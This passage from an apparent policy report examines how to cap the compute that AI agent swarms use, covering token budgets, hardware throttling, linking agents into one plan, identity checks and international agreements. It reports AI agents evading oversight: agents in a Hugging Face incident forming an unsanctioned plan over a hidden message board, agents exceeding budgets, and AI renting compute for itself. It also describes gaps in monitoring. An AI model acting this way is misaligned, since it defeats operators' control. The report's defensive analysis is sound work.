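Ye and Tan compared eight popular tools for building agents. All of them could limit running time and the number of steps, and all had at least partial support for token limits. None had a rule for how an agent may divide its budget among helpers. Suppose an agent receives a budget *B*, uses *u* itself and gives its helpers *b₁* to *bₖ*. The rule should be

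*u* + *b₁* + … + *bₖ* ≤ *B*

If a lead agent with 10 million tokens uses 1 million and gives two helpers 4 million each, it has 1 million left. One helper might use 1 million and give three helpers of its own 1 million each. The group now has six agents but still can't use more than 10 million tokens. The same holds for any number of levels, as long as every agent follows the rule. Ye and Tan would also hold back 10% to 15% for coordination and return unused tokens to a common pool.

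The test covered 50 research topics, each handled by three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a report writer) with a joint budget of 100,000 tokens. The agents' allotments never added up to more than that budget. In one trial, however, an agent allotted 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The software receives a call's token count only when the call ends, so it can block the next call but can't stop the current one. If the other two agents had used 60,000 tokens between them, the group would have used 116,000.

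In another test, pairs of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. They used an average of 3,461 tokens when they had a budget of 50,000 tokens, reminders of how much was left and at most three rounds of revision. They used an average of 34,606 when they had no budget or reminders and up to six rounds. The success rate was 53% in the first case and 60% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the agents with a budget used only 7% of it on average, the round limit and the reminders probably saved more tokens than the budget did.

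### Spending the same allowance twice

Helpers that share a budget can exceed it even when each one checks the balance first. If two helpers share 10 million tokens and each has a task that needs 7 million, both can check the balance before either has spent anything, see enough for their own task, and together use 14 million.

1. The first helper checks the balance, finds 10 million tokens and starts work.
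2. The second checks before the first has recorded any use. It also finds 10 million and starts.
3. The first finishes and records 7 million, which leaves 3 million.
4. The second finishes and records 7 million, which leaves the balance at minus 4 million.

The usual fix is a lock, which lets only one helper at a time check the balance and reserve what it needs. The first helper reserves 7 million, which leaves 3 million. That is too little for the second helper, so it has to wait. If the first uses only 5 million, it returns the other 2 million.

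Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this fault with three helpers that ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and shared a cap of 60 units, each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. All three started from the same balance and used 23 units each, so they spent 69 units in each of 30 trials. With a lock, they never exceeded the cap, but only one helper could run, because the software reserved 31 units for each call to be safe and two reservations would have come to 62. That helper used 23 of the 60 units.

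### A catalogue of budget failures

To see how often programmers run into such problems, Khan also searched the public issue reports of 21 agent software projects for terms such as "budget" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidates from 2023 to early 2026. Of these, 63 were confirmed overruns, 28 were reports of a missing or broken limit that the project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 were requests for a limit, and 5 were unclear. The table sorts all 110 by what went wrong.

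| Problem | Reports |
|---|---|
| Agents repeated failed steps in a loop | 27 |
| Costs were hard to track | 22 |
| The text sent to the model kept growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplied | 13 |
| The software had no overall budget | 12 |
| Work passed to several agents exceeded the budget | 11 |
| The software silently dropped settings meant for the model provider | 6 |
| Images and other media raised the cost | 6 |

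Two people who sorted the reports separately agreed only moderately on these categories, so the counts are rough. Khan picked projects partly because they had reported overruns, so the catalogue can't show how common the problem is. The reports also describe accidents that cost money, the most serious of which involved about $2,150. An agent trying to exceed its budget might cause different failures.

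Khan's proposed fix uses Rust, a programming language that can prevent a program from copying a value. The program can spend a budget or split it, but if it gives the same budget to two helpers, it won't compile. The cap is still enforced by subtraction while the program runs. A counter with a correct lock did just as well in the tests, so Rust's advantage is that a programmer can't forget the lock.

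Checking the cost before each call also matters. In a test with a task that kept repeating, five existing tools exceeded a two-cent cap in all 30 trials. Three of them counted steps instead of cost, and two checked the cost only after each call. Khan's version never exceeded the cap. In a small trial with an existing Rust tool, Khan's version completed 22 of 40 tasks under a five-cent cap, refused the other 18 and spent about four cents.

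None of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust. Some reasoning models use hidden tokens that the software can't limit in advance, and the protection covers only one running program. Khan recommends a shared quota service for budgets that cover many servers.

A token budget also doesn't count other kinds of computing. An agent might use a few thousand tokens to launch a training run that occupies 1,000 chips for a week, and only the scheduler would have a record of the chips. Nor does the delegation rule cover work that agents pass on without passing on tokens. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent sent its findings to another agent that already had its own budget, so both could have followed the rule.

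### Slowing down the chip

An agent with enough access to a server might be able to change the software that limits it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton, 2026) therefore proposes building limits into the chip where software can't reach them. The controls would slow a running chip by restricting its memory, since an AI chip waiting for data can't do much arithmetic.

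They tested the idea on a simulated Nvidia A100, using calculations with the dimensions of three models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A model first processes its input and then writes its answer token by token, and these two phases depend on different parts of the memory. The table shows how much performance fell when they cut each resource to one eighth or made the delay eight times longer. Flip-flops are circuits that store one bit each.

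| Control | Loss when reading | Loss when writing | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller shared cache (fast memory for the whole chip) | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer delay in reaching the cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Less data from the cache at a time | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Less access to each core's own fast memory | 63% | 17% | None |

The added circuits are negligible for a chip with billions of transistors. An 80% loss makes the work take five times as long, but no single control has this effect on both the reading and writing phases, so an operator would have to combine at least two. If an agent's model spends half its time on each phase, cutting only the cache size makes the whole job take about three times as long.

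The slowest control took about 80,000 clock cycles, or some 57 microseconds on an A100, to reach its full effect. Most of the other programs tested, such as scientific simulations and graphics, slowed much less than the AI work. Ma and Forzani expect similar results on newer chips, though the exact figures may differ. The design adds circuits, so data centres would have to buy new chips to get these controls.

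The proposal depends on something else to detect the danger and send the trigger. Ma and Forzani suggest either a detector on the chip or a trusted outside authority that signs its commands. They also assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits.

Throttling chips does not limit a plan's total computing power if the plan can spread to more chips. A thousand chips running at one fifth of their speed do the work of 200, but a plan that spreads to 5,000 throttled chips regains the computing power it had before. To enforce the cap, the operator would need to know every chip the plan uses and stop it from getting more. Throttling may also slow other agents that share those chips.

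An operator could enforce a cap by throttling a job, which could be gentler than stopping it. If a process used 1,200 chips under a limit of 1,000, the operator could slow each chip to five sixths of its speed. Aguirre's remote licences, by contrast, would stop a whole cluster when they ran out.

### Recognising separate jobs as one plan

None of these four layers would have recognised the Hugging Face group as one process. That would take a further layer that combined several kinds of record:

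- which person, program or agent started each job, across all servers
- which agent sent each request to a model, and how much compute the answer took
- which agents exchanged messages, and which wrote and read each shared file
- how many chips each job used, and for how long

The company-wide log that Larsen and Dean propose would supply much of this, but not the record of contacts. With all four, software could group agents that had been in contact, add up each group's compute and compare the total with the cap. In the earlier example of 20 agents that read one another's results, it would count one process at 10%, while the launch records list 20 processes at 0.5% each.

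The contact records would have to come from the network and the file storage. A log of official messaging tools would have missed the board in the Hugging Face incident, because the agents were not supposed to have one.

Linking every pair of agents that had any contact would soon link almost everyone, as a strict causal graph does. Around 1960, the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi worked out how this happens when contacts are random. If each agent has *c* contacts on average and *c* is more than 1, one large group forms, and its share *S* of all the agents satisfies

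*S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*)

If agents choose their contacts at random, the largest group of linked agents includes about 80% of them when they average two contacts each, but every group stays small when they average half a contact. Real agents don't choose contacts at random, but the operator would still need a cut-off for weak links, and nobody has tested where to put it.

Labels are a simpler option. SchedMD describes a setting that makes Slurm refuse any job without a valid "workload characterization" key. An operator could require each job to carry a key for its project and add up the compute used under each key. This could work for plans that people announce in advance, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face formed their plan after OpenAI had launched them, so they could only have carried the test's label.

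Another problem arises when jobs form a group while they are running. Suppose two jobs use 600 chips each, and their agents begin to share results. Together they now use 1.2% of the data centre's chips, though each was under a 1% cap when it started. The operator could pause the newer job or slow both, but either choice might penalise a customer for contact that the other customer's agent initiated.

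The records would also be sensitive, because even without the text of the messages they would show which customers' agents work together and when. To find out whether two agents share a plan, a person or another AI would probably have to read what they wrote, but AI companies have agreed not to keep transcripts for some customers. An operator could limit the intrusion by reading only the messages of groups above the cap. With a 1% cap, fewer than 100 separate groups can be above it at once, though one of them might include thousands of customers if the software linked agents too readily.

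Checking budgets before every call would slow the agents down. Khan found that asking the model provider for an exact token count took about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds, which adds 16 to 29 minutes to a task with 1,000 calls. A rough estimate takes almost no time, but by default Khan's software then reserves four to six times as much of the budget as the call uses.

A large group also needs a shared token counter. OpenAI's agents wrote about 410,000 tokens a second while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. If each call produced 1,000 tokens and the counter took a millisecond per call, it would be busy 41% of the time. A group ten times as large would overwhelm it. Each server could instead take tokens from the counter in blocks of a million and count its own use until the block ran out. The counter would then handle about four requests a second for the larger group, but each server might be left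 holding up to a million tokens that the rest of the group couldn't use.

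## Enforcing a cap across accounts, companies and countries

A scheduler or token counter works when one operator has all the records and wants to enforce the cap. But an AI process may run on several companies' chips under several names, and some operators may prefer not to limit it. An outside body, usually a government, then has to find out who has computing power and how they use it.

### Why governments look to chips

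*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) shaped much of the current argument that governments can regulate AI through its hardware. People can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects. Large-scale AI is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Suppliers can exclude a user by refusing to sell or rent chips, and officials can measure compute by counting chips and operations. Only a few firms can carry out some steps in making advanced chips, so a government has few places to watch.

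These properties help an inspector measure the total computing power *C*, but not the amount *Cᵢ* used by any one process. An inspector can count the chips in a building and estimate from its power supply how heavily they are being used. Detection also depends on the size of the process. The 100-million-token attacks in AISI's tests would occupy a single chip for about ten days, which no power meter would detect.

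Sastry and colleagues accept that small uses of compute can pose major risks, which other methods have to address. They would exempt small-scale computing from the rules, partly to protect privacy. For large-scale computing, they list options such as an international chip registry, reports from cloud providers on big training runs, and physical limits on how many chips can connect to one another. They disagree about which of these options are desirable, and they warn that controls could concentrate power and encourage evasion.

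### Laws that count training

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". The EU amended the Act in 2026 but kept this threshold (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's updated briefing *AI Act* (2025). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

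Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a developer that generates 100 private samples of training data and uses the best ten must count the computation for all 100. If a small model learns from a larger one, the larger model's training does not count, although Aguirre's output compute would include it. Running the finished model for customers does not count either. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. That margin would probably be acceptable for a share cap too, since a process with 1.3% of the chips is not much more powerful than one with 1%.

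California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above the threshold must report serious incidents, and the largest must also publish safety frameworks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Illinois will also require yearly outside audits from 2028. Only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in July 2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

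The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from July 2026, uses the same number and counts later fine-tuning toward it. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. That fits the bill's aim of sparing smaller developers, but Aguirre thinks better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous each year, which would call for lowering the threshold. The bill would also let the government restrict a particular model for a limited time. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) puts the limit at 45 days for a provisional order and 90 days for a final one, which officials could renew only on a fresh finding. Such an order could presumably limit how many copies of a model run, which would be closer to a cap than the thresholds are.

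A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below all these thresholds, and then run it on every chip in the 100,000-chip data centre from the earlier examples. At full speed, the model's agents would perform more than 10²⁵ operations in 28 hours without bringing it any closer to a threshold.

### One party, many names

A rule about running agents would have to apply to whoever runs them, because one person may have several accounts. If each account may use 1% of a system, someone with forty accounts can use 40%.

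In 2002, John Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed how hard it is to prevent this in a network without a trusted authority. (The name comes from a book about a woman with many personalities.) A computer on the network sees only names and messages. The only direct way for two names to prove that they belong to two parties is to do something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solve two hard puzzles in the time that one computer needs for one. Douceur found that such tests fail in several ways:

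- A party with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest member can solve 1,000 puzzles at once and pass as 1,000 members.
- If the tests take place at different times, the same computer can take them one after another under any number of names.
- If existing members vouch for new ones, a party with enough false names can use them to admit as many more as it likes.

The tests would work if every member had nearly the same resources and took them at the same time. Douceur thought neither condition was realistic in a large system. The first is a particular problem for a compute cap, because nobody would need a cap if all parties had about the same amount of compute.

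A trusted authority solves the problem, and it doesn't have to be a government office. Douceur includes organisations that assign network addresses and manufacturers that build a secret key into each device. The signed messages from chips in Aguirre's licensing scheme would serve the same purpose, though a key identifies the chip, not its user. Within one data centre, the operator can act as the authority for every agent it launches. Customers are harder to identify, since the operator usually knows only what they wrote on a form.

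### The mining pool that promised to stay under 40%

A Bitcoin miner's influence depends on computing power, not on how many names the miner uses. A cap is hard to enforce because a miner can split one computer's work between two names without losing anything. The history of Bitcoin's largest mining pools, which combine many people's computers and share the rewards, is the nearest thing to a trial of a voluntary share cap.

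In January 2014 the pool GHash.IO was approaching half of Bitcoin's computing power, which would be enough to control which payments went through. Worried miners left, and its share fell from 42% to 38% in less than a day, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Miners Ditch Ghash.io Pool Over Fears of 51% Attack*. The pool promised to stay below 40% but broke that promise in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014). Svensson (2014), in *Bitcoin 'mining pool' promises to stay small*, reported that the pool had briefly passed 50%.

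In July GHash.IO again promised to limit its share of Bitcoin's hashrate, this time to 39.99%, according to CoinDesk's *GHash Commits to 40% Hashrate Cap at Bitcoin Mining Summit*. The pool would ask miners to go elsewhere when its share got that high. SiliconANGLE objected that the pool had no way to enforce the limit beyond warning miners, while a rival pool, BTC Guild, had a plan to raise its fees and stop taking new members.

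GHash.IO did shrink, and in October 2016 it announced it was closing. But *October 23rd 2016 Mining Pool Statistics* (organofcorti, 2016) attributes most of the decline to a security flaw that other pools had already fixed and GHash.IO left open for months. Some miners had moved because of the pool's size. The decline is therefore weak evidence that the promise worked.

Mining later became concentrated again, this time under several names. *A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools* (Romiti, 2019) found that three pools together had more than half of the computing power for the first half of 2018, and that the hardware maker Bitmain owned the two largest. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) describes a group of smaller pools that seem to have passed on work from Bitmain's AntPool as their own. Together they had about 40% of the computing power from 2023 to mid-2024. mainnet.observer's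 *AntPool & Friends* explains that many of the smaller pools kept their usual labels, so anyone going by the labels would have seen several pools, each well under 40%.

b10c relies on close similarities between the instructions that the pools sent to their miners. This is strong circumstantial evidence but not proof. It was possible only because outsiders can join a pool and see its instructions, and because Bitcoin publishes every block. An AI company's workloads are private, so outsiders would have much less chance of noticing that two of its customers were really one.

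### Checking cloud customers

Governments could require companies that rent out chips to identify their customers, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed later that year, would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, ask what the compute was for, and have a way to shut the customer's work down.

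The laws that California and New York did pass apply only to developers and leave out such duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that the more demanding state proposals failed, while milder ones close to existing industry practice became law.

A provider enforcing a share cap could thoroughly check only the customers with at least 0.1% of its chips, of whom there can be at most 1,000, and check the rest lightly. Someone who stayed below 0.1% on each account would need more than ten accounts to pass a 1% cap. Lowering the threshold to 0.01% would raise that number to more than a hundred, but the provider might then have to thoroughly check as many as 10,000 customers. Each additional account also gives the provider another chance to notice that something is wrong. A good check would include finding out who ultimately owns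 a company, because one owner can register several.

Identity checks would also make it harder for an AI to rent compute for itself, a concern Trazzi and Yampolskiy raised in 2018. A person or company would have to take responsibility for the account. But a real customer who has passed the check may later let an agent use the account, and the check would not prevent that.

Cloud providers and AI companies also see different customers. If an AI company rents 30% of a provider's chips, the provider sees one customer, while the AI company sees perhaps a million users. A 1% cap at the provider would stop the AI company from operating, but exempting the company would leave the provider with no control over the agents running on those chips. The AI company would therefore have to enforce the cap on its users in its own software.

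Identity checks also fail when several genuine customers pursue one plan. They can show that twenty accounts belong to twenty people, but not that those people's agents are working separately. In the Hugging Face incident, all the agents ran for a single company whose identity was known.

### A plan spread over several providers

A share cap has the advantage of still holding when a customer rents from several providers. If each provider limits the customer to 1% of its chips, the customer can't have more than 1% of the providers' combined chips. A customer with 1,000 of one provider's 100,000 chips and 5,000 of another's 500,000 has 6,000 of 600,000, which is still 1%. Providers could therefore enforce the cap without telling one another who their customers are. With an absolute cap of 1,000 chips, five providers that each enforced the limit correctly would together allow a customer 5,000.

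This holds only if every provider takes part. Let *u* be the fraction of all compute that belongs to operators who don't enforce the cap, and *a* the cap at the others. If the operators outside the scheme give one plan everything they have, its share can reach

*u* + (1 − *u*)*a*

If a tenth of all compute is outside the scheme and the cap is 1%, a single process could use up to 10.9% of the total by taking all the uncapped compute and 1% of the rest. Lowering the cap to 0.1% reduces that maximum only to about 10.1%. Past a certain point, persuading another operator to join reduces it far more than tightening the cap.

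Providers that work separately can also miss links between agents. Suppose two agents at one provider never contact each other, but both exchange results with a third agent at another provider. The first provider would see two unrelated customers in its records and let each use a full 1%. To detect the connection, the two providers would have to share records of contacts between agents, which are much more sensitive than totals of computing use.

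### Training across distant sites

Limits like Aguirre's on clusters with high-speed links made sense when all the chips training a large model had to be in one place, because they had to exchange enormous amounts of data after every step.

Researchers have since reduced those exchanges. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team described DiLoCo, a method in which eight groups of chips train copies of a model separately and combine their results only occasionally. In their tests, the model did as well as one trained in the ordinary way, with 500 times less communication. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, with up to 112 H100 chips on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10²² operations, some 650 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. So by 2024 a small model could be trained on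 chips that were far apart, and the methods have had two years to improve since.

Sastry and colleagues define a cluster as any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. A cap based on this definition would cover a distributed training run, but an inspector couldn't measure the whole cluster by visiting one building.

For a swarm of agents, connection speed is even less of a constraint, because agents exchange text. OpenAI's agents averaged about 8.5 messages a second on the Navier–Stokes problem. If a message averaged 1,000 tokens, the agents produced roughly 34 kilobytes of text a second, which an ordinary home internet connection could carry. They could have worked in a hundred cities, and a limit on cluster size or on the links between chips would not have slowed them.

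### An agreement between countries

The most detailed plan for enforcing compute limits on governments is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe.

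The agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same ceiling as Miotti's. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, such as INTELLECT-1, would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A hundred such sites working together could in principle reach 10²⁴ in a week, so the limit on each site must be paired with some way to detect cooperation between sites.

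Scher and colleagues would have governments find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Controls built into the chips could later make some of this unnecessary. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, because they could make a small training run dangerous. Scher and colleagues expect this restriction to be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, though interviews with researchers will reveal less as AI agents take over more of the research.

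The thresholds apply to training, and the agreement is meant to keep today's useful applications available. Inspectors would first check whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. A swarm of agents running an existing model in a monitored facility would presumably pass that check whatever its size. Outside the monitored facilities, 16 H100s running a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B at a tenth of full speed could process 100 million tokens in about 14 hours, enough for one of the cyberattack attempts in AISI's tests.

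This gap exists because the agreement is meant to prevent a more capable AI from being built, while a cap on running agents is meant for models that already exist. The two would fit together fairly well, since the agreement would provide a reliable count of the world's chips and give inspectors access to most of them. To enforce the cap, the inspectors would also need the process records from inside each data centre.

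Scher and colleagues believed the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at the time, but that advances in AI would weaken it. They acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

### Who might defeat a cap

Different opponents call for different safeguards. The table sets out the main ones in general terms.

| Who might defeat the cap | Main safeguard | What remains |
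|---|---|---|
| An AI agent | Limits in software and chips that the agent can't alter, and restricted network access | Agents that stay within their own limits and cooperate |
| A customer | Identity checks and records that link accounts | False owners, and genuine customers working together |
| A company | Outside audits, penalties and protection for whistleblowers | Hidden or mislabelled compute |
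| A state | Chip tracking and inspections by other states | Secret facilities and open refusal |

Each safeguard depends on a more powerful party that wants the cap to hold. The operator restrains the agent, the provider checks the customer, and the government audits the company. If the more powerful party changes its mind, the controls below it stop working, however well designed they are. For example, an AI company that decides to give one swarm half of its chips can have its staff change the setting in its scheduler.

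States have no such authority above them. Scher and colleagues distinguish secret violations, which inspections are meant to uncover, from open ones, which inspections can't prevent. For open violations, they would rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the offending project. Such measures may be credible against a training run that the researchers believe could end in human extinction. A government seems unlikely to take the same risks because another country let one process use 3% of a data centre.

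### The cost of going first

A company that caps its own computing power may lose ground to one that doesn't. Finance Magnates' *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit* reports that GHash.IO, a Bitcoin mining pool, made this complaint in 2014 when it asked other pools to commit to the same cap, since any of them might replace it as the largest.

A cap would have little effect on most of an AI company's work, because the company could still use all its chips and few jobs come near 1% of them. It would slow the largest projects, which may also matter most in a race. A 0.1% cap might have added 11 days to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, and in that time an uncapped rival with the same idea could have published first. Customers who wanted very large swarms would also switch to uncapped companies.

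A share cap is also unfair to smaller companies. Under a 1% cap, a company with a million chips could give one process 10,000, while a company with 10,000 chips could give it only 100. The smaller company would have good reason to merge with a larger one or ask for an exemption, and mergers would leave more compute under fewer owners. An absolute cap sets the same limit for both companies and would probably not affect the smaller one.

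A law that covers every competitor can remove much of the disadvantage of going first. Crowell & Moring point out that the three state laws reach any developer, wherever it is based, whose models people in those states can use. A cap written the same way would cover a foreign company that wanted American customers, but not one that kept its best model at home for its own research.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A country that capped only its largest processes would lose its lead more slowly, because its companies could keep training new models.
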